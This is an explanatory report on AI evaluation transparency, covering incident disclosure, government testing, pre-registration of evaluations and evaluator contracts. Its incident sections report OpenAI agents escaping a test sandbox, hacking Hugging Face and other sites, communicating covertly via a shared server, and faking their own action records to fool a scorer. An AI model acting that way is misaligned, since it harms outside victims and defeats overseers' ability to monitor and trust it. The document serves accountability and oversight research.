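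According to WIRED, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff after Cunningham left that the company should not avoid hard subjects but should also build solutions to the problems it raised. A company can reasonably decide that its economists should work on some questions and leave others to universities. Heavy review is another possible explanation. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, left in 2024 because the publishing constraints had "become too much". He attributed them to the company's high profile and the many angles from which it reviewed its output, which would slow favourable papers as well. An outsider would need a list of the team's proposals and drafts, with what happened to each, to tell these explanations apart, and nobody outside OpenAI has such a list.

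### OpenAI's agent incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

- May 8–26: During training runs, agents attacked Artifactory, a server that gave them access to software packages. They used it to leave each other messages, and by May 26 some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at around that time.
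- June 27: A security alert led staff to agents that were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- July 5: After the server failed, staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI told its maker about the flaw the next day and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7.
- July 11–13: Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
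- July 16: Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected.
- July 20: OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face. It told the public on July 21.
- August 5: OpenAI staff described the message board at a security conference and revealed that the activity had begun in May.
- August 26: OpenAI published its technical report. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a separate analysis of the week of the attack.
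- Early September: Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum. OpenAI had not disclosed this, according to MacDonald (2026), in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.
- September 16: OpenAI disclosed six more incidents. They were the first reports under its new disclosure framework, as Forlini notes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026).
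- September 24: Outside researchers reported further undisclosed attacks, including on Australian government websites and the University of New Mexico. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, writes that the agents might still have been active in recent weeks.
- October 16: Fortune reported four more disclosures, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI called two of the incidents "critical", but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.
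- November 16: California sued OpenAI.

The delay in disclosing the Hugging Face incident itself seems to have happened mostly because OpenAI's monitoring did not reveal sooner that its own agents were responsible. Once the company knew, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later.

The failure to act on the earlier warnings is harder to excuse. Staff had seen the message board by late May and again in June, and knew by July 5 that the server was compromised. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' communication, and concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". As with the control rods at Chernobyl, some people had the information, but those who could have acted on it either did not have it or did not grasp what it meant. This stopped the finding before anyone wrote an incident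 report, and suggests disorganisation more than a decision to hide something.

There is less public information about the later incidents. OpenAI may not have known about the German wiki or the Australian websites before outsiders found them, or it may have known and still been investigating, or chosen to keep quiet. To tell which, readers would need to know when the company discovered each incident and when it told the public. Slow discovery suggests poor monitoring, but a long delay between discovery and disclosure needs a better explanation, such as giving a victim time to change its passwords, which usually takes days rather than months.

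The Attorney General of California makes a more serious accusation in *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, alleging that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed the state's investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident it knew about. It allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has yet tested these claims. If they are true, the refusal to hand over details is better evidence of intent than any of the delays, because OpenAI knew by then what the state was asking for. But companies often resist subpoenas because they are too broad or would expose trade secrets, whether or not the contents are embarrassing.

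The number of incidents depends heavily on what counts as one. OpenAI's disclosures in September and October covered ten incidents, compared with 80 or more in the complaint. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Many of these may be trivial, but if a developer sets its own threshold for disclosure, readers cannot tell whether it published the worst incidents or those that were easiest to explain.

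The August report also left out the specific prompt that OpenAI's researchers had given the agents, and OpenAI did not respond when Forlini asked about the omission. OpenAI may have thought the prompt was unimportant. The report included none of the code excerpts that Hugging Face had included in its own account a month earlier.

It is unclear whether any of the new laws required these disclosures. No injuries were reported at Hugging Face, so the most likely category under SB 53 is deception that gets around a developer's controls. The agents altered records of their actions to fool the automated scorer, but lawyers could dispute whether that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In the EU, the exclusion for research prototypes might apply to the unreleased model behind most of the attack. It would be harder to apply to the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since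 released.

As with the older cases, the known incidents are a biased sample, because outsiders are unlikely to notice when agents attack only the developer's own computers.

### CAISSI and the White House

The US government's main AI testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department. It used to publish reports on how safely certain AI systems performed but stopped, and by August 2026 Congress was asking why. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, adds that CAISSI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. For this it cites two former officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff.

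A month earlier, the White House had been planning to bring in three senior CAISI officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help run the centre six months before. A White House official cited coordination problems as a reason.

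CAISSI's critics worry that officials could change or play down its findings to please the technology industry. Supporters of moving the centre closer to the president think it might get more attention and money there. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI, but pointed to the president's new AI task force and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned.

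So far there is no public evidence that anyone has changed a CAISSI finding. Publication has stopped, but there is little evidence about why. Leadership turnover could have halted it for a while, whatever CAISSI's tests showed. The centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in since. That explanation would become weaker if CAISSI continued testing models and passing the results to the White House without publishing any of them.

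The new arrangement still creates a risk because the White House has a conflict of interest, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. It wants American AI companies to lead the world, and it may also decide what the public learns about their models.

In early November 2026, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration would also not release information on its voluntary framework for testing models, under which companies give the government early access to them. As a result, outsiders don't even know which models the government tests or what happens when one fails.

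Protecting test questions or companies' own material could justify withholding parts of the framework, but not withholding a list of the models tested or a general description of the tests. The refusal is clearly deliberate, but it does not prove that officials are hiding an unfavourable finding.

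## Registering an evaluation before its results are known

Outsiders can't tell which results are missing unless they have a list of the studies that OpenAI or the US government has begun. Pre-registration creates such a list. Before anyone knows how a test will turn out, the evaluator files a public, dated entry saying that it will run the test and how.

### How a missing result becomes visible

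Someone other than the evaluator has to keep the register, because an evaluator that controlled the dates could backdate an entry or delete an awkward one. Psychologists use online services such as AsPredicted and OSF Registries. For an AI evaluation, the process would have four steps:

1. Once the plan is final, and before the first scored trial, the evaluator submits it to the register.
2. The register's operator publishes the entry with a date and a number, and keeps the original text. Any later change to the plan appears as a dated amendment.
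3. The evaluator runs the test and posts the result under the same number by the date it promised.
4. If that date passes without a result, anyone can see that the entry is overdue and ask why.

Suppose a developer runs ten evaluations and four have alarming results. It publishes all six reassuring results but only one of the alarming ones. Readers see one alarming result in seven, when the true share is four in ten.

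If a developer registers all ten of its tests but publishes only seven results, one of them alarming, readers know that three results are missing. The true share of alarming results is between 10%, if all three were reassuring, and 40%, if all three were alarming. In general, if a developer registers N tests and publishes P results, of which A are alarming, the true share is between A/N and (A + N − P)/N. Each missing result widens the range by 1/N, which is ten percentage points here.

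Readers still don't know where in that range the truth lies, but they can ask for three specific results. The developer also has more reason to publish every reassuring result if readers assume the worst about overdue ones. A developer with a contractual veto over publication can still keep an outside evaluator's result secret, but it can't hide that the result is overdue.

The calculation fails if the developer registers only some of its tests or presents an alarming result as reassuring, both of which drug companies have done.

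### What medicine's experience shows

Drug companies send the FDA their plans before trials begin and must report the results of all their main trials to get a drug approved, so the agency's files work like a register. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what medical journals published about them.

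The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive, and 3 appeared as negative. A doctor who relied on journals would have thought 94% of the trials were positive, when the FDA's figure was 51%. The published results also inflated the drugs' measured effect by 32% overall.

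Knowing the number of trials would not have been enough to correct this. A reader who knew that there were 74 trials, and saw 48 apparently positive results among the 51 published, would have put the positive share between 65% and 96%. The true figure is outside that range because of the 11 disguised results, which the reader could have spotted only by also knowing in advance which outcome each trial was meant to measure.

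This study is strong evidence that the published record was distorted, because it compares the published trials with the full set. It can't show whether companies withheld the papers or journals rejected them. It also shows the limits of reporting only to a regulator, as California's law allows for some AI risk assessments. The FDA had the negative results, but the literature doctors read was still misleading.

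Some negative trials appeared only in articles that combined several trials. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* found that 32 of the same 74 trials never had an article of their own, but that 23 of those 32 appeared in pooled publications. For these 23, readers could find the individual trial's result on its original question just 22% of the time. A register should therefore require a separate result for each entry.

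Reporting later improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013 in a follow-up study. Companies had accurately published all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%, compared with 11% of negative trials of the older drugs). By then the United States had a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, and a 2007 law had made registration compulsory for many trials. Turner and colleagues credit such changes with a major role, but accept that lawsuits and publicity about antidepressants might have had the same effect without them.

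Eight of the 15 negative trials in the follow-up's list have a public registry number, and companies reported six of those eight accurately. Of the seven without a number, companies reported only one accurately and never published the other six. This fits the idea that registered trials are harder to bury. But five of the seven trials without a number tested the same drug, vilazodone, so one company's habits could explain most of the difference.

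Registration may also stop researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the data. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied 55 large US government-funded trials of heart drugs and supplements. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered in advance, and 17 of them found a benefit on their main outcome. All 25 later trials were registered before publication, and only 2 found such a benefit. Twelve of the 25 found a benefit on some other heart-related measure, which researchers might once have presented as the main result. But ordinary heart care was also improving, which makes a new treatment's benefit harder to detect, and the funder had become more involved in running trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their design cannot show what caused the decline.

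A registered report goes further than a registered plan because the journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results, so it can't reject the paper for dull or unwelcome results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported it in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. This too is a correlation, and researchers may choose the format for riskier ideas.

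Pre-registration may do less without a promise to publish. When psychologists matched 193 pre-registered studies with 193 similar unregistered ones, the share of positive results was 69% in the pre-registered group and 68% in the unregistered group. An AI register would probably achieve more if its entries committed evaluators to publish as well as to follow a plan.

### Enforcing a duty to report

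The 2007 law requires sponsors to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year. It exempts many studies, including the earliest drug trials, as *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains. In March 2026 the FDA reminded sponsors of their duty and said that 29.6% of the trials it had analysed lacked results, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Results that do appear are often late. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined 6,763 studies linked to new drugs and found that the average time to posting exceeded the one-year limit.

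*Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* gives the maximum fine as $14,724 per study per day, which is about $5.4 million a year for one overdue trial. But the FDA has been reluctant to punish anyone. By April 2026 it had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports two more letters from October. When campaigners petitioned the agency to impose fines, it agreed to publish its preliminary notices but refused to commit to penalties, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. The 2022 antidepressant study put uncollected fines at more than $5 billion in total.

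Even so, most sponsors covered by the law report their results. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found summary results on the register for 46% of 1,091 trials, while earlier research found them for 77% of trials under a federal mandate. It concludes that mandates seem to help even if nobody enforces the fines, though the two groups of trials may differ in other ways.

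Public embarrassment may be part of the reason. The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute uses the register to list overdue trials, with each trial's sponsor and how many days late it is. The institute started because the FDA was not tracking compliance publicly. Outsiders could do the same for AI evaluations if the entries included reporting dates.

Those dates need to be fixed in advance. Some researchers have left finished trials marked "ongoing" to avoid disclosing the results, according to earlier work cited in *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials*. An AI developer could do the same if its deadline depended on when it declared a test complete.

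In 2004, medical journal editors announced that they would stop publishing trials that had not been registered in advance. Registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005, though some journals still publish unregistered trials. AI developers release most of their safety results on their own websites, so no editor can reject them for being unregistered. A regulator, funder or large customer would have to insist on registration instead.

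### Proposals and early examples in AI

AI evaluators have unusual freedom to get the answer they want, because each extra run costs so little. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency for a number seen earlier to pull a later estimate towards it. Of the 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings Vaccaro tried, some produced strong anchoring, some produced none and some produced the reverse.

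AI conferences and journals did not require pre-registration as of October 2025, according to *Reproducibility* (2025), which proposes that they should. Some reporting standards already encourage it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers tests of whether a model could help someone cause chemical or biological harm, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion about the risk. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered this in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, asks whether a publicly verifiable, timestamped plan existed before the evaluation was built. A plan registered privately with a third party would stop a developer from changing its threshold later, but the public would not notice if the developer withheld the whole evaluation.

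The ten members of the AAIMES Network, a group of government institutes, agree that evaluators should specify what a test is for before running it, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators could publish that statement as the first line of an entry in a public register.

A few researchers have pre-registered tests of AI models. The most useful example is *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, by Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026). P-hacking means trying many versions of an analysis and reporting the one that gives the desired answer. Their solution is to register a plan and run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so nobody can have tested the plan on that model beforehand.

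One study used two tasks in which any apparent effect had to be false. In the first, models looked for AI-written text in 100 peer reviews from 2020, before such text was common. In the second, they judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the second day was the right answer about half the time. Across 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings, 74% of the false effects in the first task and 73% in the second disappeared with the next model.

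Thomas and colleagues registered their own plan on March 25, 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the previous model did not produce one on Grok 4.20.

Much of the improvement in the food task may be due to chance. A false effect there meant choosing the second day at least 53 times in 100, which would happen about 31% of the time with a coin flip. So about 69% of the false effects that arose by chance would disappear in an independent repeat, close to the 73% observed. The new model may have added little, but under the registered plan the researchers still had to repeat the test and accept the result.

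Other projects have kept records of their changes. *Gubernaut* (2026) locked its plan and results for one set of models before adding another, so that readers could see it had not kept adding models until the results came out as hoped. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) logged 147 amendments to its plans and kept every negative result. In none of these examples was a developer testing its own unreleased model for dangerous behaviour, which is where the motive to suppress results would be strongest.

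### What an entry would need

The table adapts templates by Vaccaro and by Thomas and colleagues to the imagined test of whether a model obeys stop orders.

| Field | Example entry | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version and settings, or a rule for choosing a future model | Replacing the model with a better-behaved one |
| Tasks | 100 trials, with a stop order halfway through each | Dropping the tasks on which the model fails |
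| Elicitation effort | 40 hours of work on prompts, the tools and computing power allowed, and all pilot runs so far | Making a model look safe by barely trying |
| Scoring | Any further work after the order is a failure; repeat a crashed trial once | Counting only failures that last more than five minutes |
| Threshold | The model fails if it ignores more than 5 orders in 100 | Raising the limit after seeing 12 failures |
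| Reporting date | 60 days after the planned last trial, whatever the result | Endless rounds of comments |

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, for example by improving the prompts or giving it tools. It matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, because an evaluator who makes little effort may find nothing and report that the model is safe. Unless the evaluator records that effort, readers can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the test was too weak to find it.

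### Objections

Many evaluations are improvised. Testers trying to break a model's safeguards, for example, follow up whatever works, so they can't describe every prompt in advance. Vaccaro proposes allowing this exploration but labeling it as exploratory, and letting evaluators register rules for later stages, such as using harder tasks if a pilot proves too easy. *Best Practice*, also from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AAIMES), tells evaluators who change a test as they go to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

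Even a very short entry can expose suppression. NIST could have registered its two-day exercise in Arlington by giving the date, the systems involved and a deadline for the report. That would not have constrained the testers, but the public would have known that a report was due. An entry this short does not protect against a misleading analysis.

Models also change so often that a detailed plan may soon be out of date. Thomas and colleagues deal with this by registering a rule for choosing the next model, precise enough for an outsider to apply. In their sample, a researcher who registered on a random day would have waited a median of 10 days for the next eligible release. That delay is short enough for most research, but a developer about to decide on a launch would need to have registered the test earlier, while the model was still in training. Companies may also update a model without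 changing its name, so Vaccaro recommends recording the date of access and keeping complete logs.

It is harder to stop an evaluator from running the test in secret and registering it only if the result is good. Vaccaro says cheap experiments make pre-registration more necessary, in reply to Horton and colleagues, who argue that it has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She asks researchers to disclose their pilot runs. They could lie, but their false statement would be on the record, and colleagues or leaked logs could later contradict it.

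Registering an evaluation for a model that doesn't exist yet is a stronger safeguard when outside researchers do it, because they can't run the model early. It doesn't bind the model's developer, which can test versions long before release. Registering before training ends would help, but the developer could still run unregistered tests on early versions. An outside evaluator could register its plan before it gets access to the model, which would at least prevent the developer from choosing among the evaluator's results.

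The last objection is that a published test may end up in the training data of later models. Holding back a few questions may not prevent this. The AAIMES Network warns that developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training. It thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce the risk substantially.

An evaluator can register a test without revealing its questions by publishing the purpose, number of tasks, threshold and reporting date, and leaving the exact prompts with a trusted third party. It can also publish a hash of the full plan, a short fingerprint of the file that lets readers check later that nobody has changed it. A developer who reads the public entry could still train its model to obey stop orders in general. That would improve safety if the model also obeyed them outside the test, and hidden variations in the tasks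 would help show whether it did.

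## Contracts that let outside evaluators publish

A public register can show that an outside evaluator's result is overdue, but the evaluator's contract with the developer usually determines whether anyone gets to read it. Evaluators sign these contracts to get access that only the developer can provide. Without it, independent auditors typically reach AI systems only through public APIs, the interfaces that customers' software uses, and rarely see training data or model code, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. In return for better access, the developer asks for some control over what the evaluator publishes.

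### Comment, redaction and veto

A right to comment lets the developer read a draft and point out mistakes, but the evaluator decides what to change. A veto lets the developer block the whole report without giving a reason. In the imagined test of stop orders, a developer with a right to comment could argue that the scoring was too strict, and the evaluator could still publish the 12 failures along with the developer's reply. Boots had a veto over Betty Dong's thyroid study, and Dong withdrew an accepted paper because the company might sue to enforce the veto.

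AI developers often ask for the right to redact evaluators' reports. How much this lets them hide depends on the wording. If the developer can remove "any non-public information", it has something close to a veto, because the result of an unpublished test is non-public. A safer clause would list what the developer may remove, such as trade secrets, customers' data and prompts that defeat safeguards. It would also bar the developer from removing the number of trials, the number of failures or the conclusion.

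Even a right to comment needs a deadline, like the one in the University of California's rules, or the developer can keep asking for another round of comments. The contract can also let the evaluator publish if the developer hasn't replied by the deadline.

### What sponsors of drug trials can block

Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, read the protocols of 647 clinical trials with industry involvement. Six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved them between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication, and in 393 of those (86%) the company could block a manuscript or at least review it first. When a company sponsored the trial, only 3% of the agreements explicitly left researchers free to publish, compared with 64% when the researchers sponsored it themselves with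 some help from industry.

The 86% figure includes companies with only review rights as well as those with a veto. Kasenda and colleagues originally counted the two groups separately but merged them, partly because the protocols were so ambiguous. They cite a smaller Danish study by Gøtzsche and colleagues, which found that sponsors could have prevented publication in half of 88 trials. The ambiguity is itself a problem, because a researcher who can't tell whether the sponsor has a veto may sign without objecting to it.

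It is also unclear how often companies used these rights. In Kasenda and colleagues' sample, the same share of company-sponsored and researcher-sponsored trials, 60%, led to a full journal article. This suggests that the clauses rarely stopped publication altogether, but the evidence is weak because the two kinds of trial differed in other ways. Publication rates also don't measure any changes that companies made to the articles.

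Readers of those articles seldom learned about the terms. Of the 268 published trials whose agreements Kasenda and colleagues could read, 197 (74%) had articles that did not mention the agreement. Another 25 articles suggested that the authors were free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of those trials restricted publication. *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (2021) found similar constraints in more recent trials, and the researchers running them never told participants about the constraints. An AI evaluator that calls itself independent should therefore also publish the relevant clauses.

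Medical journals have some power over these contracts. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors recommends that researchers avoid agreements that interfere with their access to the full data or their ability to analyse, interpret and submit the results. Kasenda and colleagues also quote advice that editors may refuse to consider a paper if the sponsor has asserted control over the authors' right to publish. This gives a company that wants a journal article to promote its drug a reason to give up its veto over publication. AI evaluators rarely have to satisfy an editor who applies such a rule.

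### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of an AI investigation in unusual detail. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research and was on contract to METR. Over three visits between July 29 and August 16, they spent six days at OpenAI studying how its agents came to attack Hugging Face. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had used a shared message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

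OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI requested the one about whether the cybersecurity test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was worth asking, even though a developer might hope to shift some blame that way. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to complete in the permitted way, and the investigators concluded that this drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

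The agreement excluded other questions:

- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
- how the behaviour arose during training
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the security breach went
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate

OpenAI also set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13. It chose to start when a model first gained administrator access to the server agents were using, and to end with the last significant attack on Hugging Face. These limits were sensible for a study of one attack, but they left out the message boards that agents had used since May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The main objection to the terms is that OpenAI could exclude the questions on which the company, rather than its agents, might have looked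 worst. The investigation could not address why staff failed to act on the warnings in May and June. Readers can at least see this gap, because OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms.

Access mattered even more than scope. OpenAI first planned a single two-day visit and provided about 80 transcripts (records of an agent's reasoning and actions), then about 200 more. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the first visit, the investigators asked for broader data but offered to proceed without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to have them proceed without it because collecting everything would have taken much longer.

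On the second visit, the investigators tested how complete the transcripts were by picking random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages related to the attack, they could trace only three to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them.

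The investigators discovered only on the third visit that agents had successfully faked parts of their own records, so that one command appeared in the transcript while another ran. At least 96 transcripts contained such tests. If OpenAI had ended the work after the second visit, the investigators could have published an honest report that missed one of their most important findings.

OpenAI gave four rounds of comments on drafts, taking one to five days for each. The report came out 25 days after the investigators submitted their first draft. OpenAI had a reason to be quick because it was preparing its own account for release on the same day. If a developer has no such reason, the evaluator would need a deadline in the contract.

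OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, though the private version contained more than 100, and removed details such as how the main model was trained and how long the transcripts were. It said it was protecting intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased many of the other quotations and labeled them as such. They left out one agent's reasoning about whether a faked record would fool the scorer because they weren't sure enough of its meaning to paraphrase it.

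According to a redaction statement near the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes otherwise. This is useful, but it does not cover excluded questions or passages that the investigators themselves softened. They changed some of the emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback. They also disclose that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Martin describes this kind of indirect pressure. Removing the developer's veto would not eliminate it, because an evaluator would still want to be invited back.

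### Three sets of terms compared

METR has also worked with Anthropic, under terms that changed during 2026. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. A larger study in November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees working on that study at Anthropic for 11 weeks, and they held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

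| | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, October | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' access | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts | The internal risk report only | Eleven weeks on site, interviews and internal data |
| Developer's power over the text | Remove any non-public information | Veto publication or remove any part | Remove any non-public information |
| What the developer removed | Quotations, training details and some figures | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

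Anthropic had the most power in October and removed nothing, although the review was unflattering. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also wrote in the published review that examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

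METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was also critical, and found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Together the two reviews are good evidence that Anthropic has tolerated criticism, but weaker evidence that a veto is harmless. A reviewer may write more cautiously when the developer can block the text, and outsiders cannot know how many reviews developers have blocked.

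In the November study, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, since competitors could learn from how Anthropic sped up its research. But METR also found that much of the missing evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so other researchers might have drawn different conclusions from it.

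Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, objects to relying on an evaluator's judgment in this way. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that a trusted evaluator's verdict is a poor substitute for evidence that others can examine, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control.

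An evaluator that sees the full documents can still reveal a good deal. Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an unpublished version that expressed more doubt. The central estimate in that version was slightly below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. The public statement matched the best estimate but left out much of the doubt. METR could point this out because it had read the unpublished version and had permission to write about it.

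On October 15 Anthropic announced that it was broadening METR's access, letting METR's team use the company's internal systems much as employees do, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026), but it can require METR to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

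Outside access can also turn up findings the developer has missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real systems, and found three. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic staff noticed a set the search had overlooked that contained a fourth case (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)).

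### What a redaction statement needs

A statement about redactions is credible only if its author has seen the redacted material and the developer cannot edit the statement. METR's November contract gave it the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the removed material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

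In the report on stop orders, the evaluators might reassure readers by writing, "The developer removed the exact prompts. This does not affect our conclusion that the model failed." A more worrying statement might be, "The developer removed the results for two of the five types of task, and our conclusion depends partly on them." The developer could keep its secrets in both cases, but only in the second would readers learn that they cannot check the conclusion.

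Listing what a public report omits also helps. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato explained in an online comment that the public version left out details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato said none of this affected METR's conclusions. A list like this belongs in the report, where every reader will find it.

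Developers can't easily argue that redaction statements are impractical. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and a single redaction statement applies to all four.

### Payment, disputes and the end of a contract

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. The investigators needed these to analyse transcripts too long for people to read. The credits were therefore less of a temptation than a fee, but they still made the investigators depend on the company. OpenAI also limited how much text they could process per minute, and raised that limit tenfold between the first visit and the last. Without the increase, they would have finished much less of the analysis.

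A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have the leading AI companies pay into a common fund for independent assessments. Donations now cover some of the cost but are unpredictable. With a common fund, an evaluator that criticised one developer would not lose its income from that developer, though the companies as a group would still be paying.

Contracts also need a way to settle disagreements about redactions. OpenAI and the investigators negotiated wording that both could accept, and if they couldn't agree, the investigators could use the redaction statement to say that something important was missing. This is quick and cheap, but the developer still decides what is removed. A stronger contract would name a referee whom both sides trust to read the disputed passage in confidence and decide, by a fixed date, whether it falls into a category that the developer may remove.

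The developer can also end the arrangement. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties, Gyges argues, would probably have to decline the audit. Publishing the contract would show readers how much the evaluator depends on the developer's goodwill, though it would not remove this conflict of interest.

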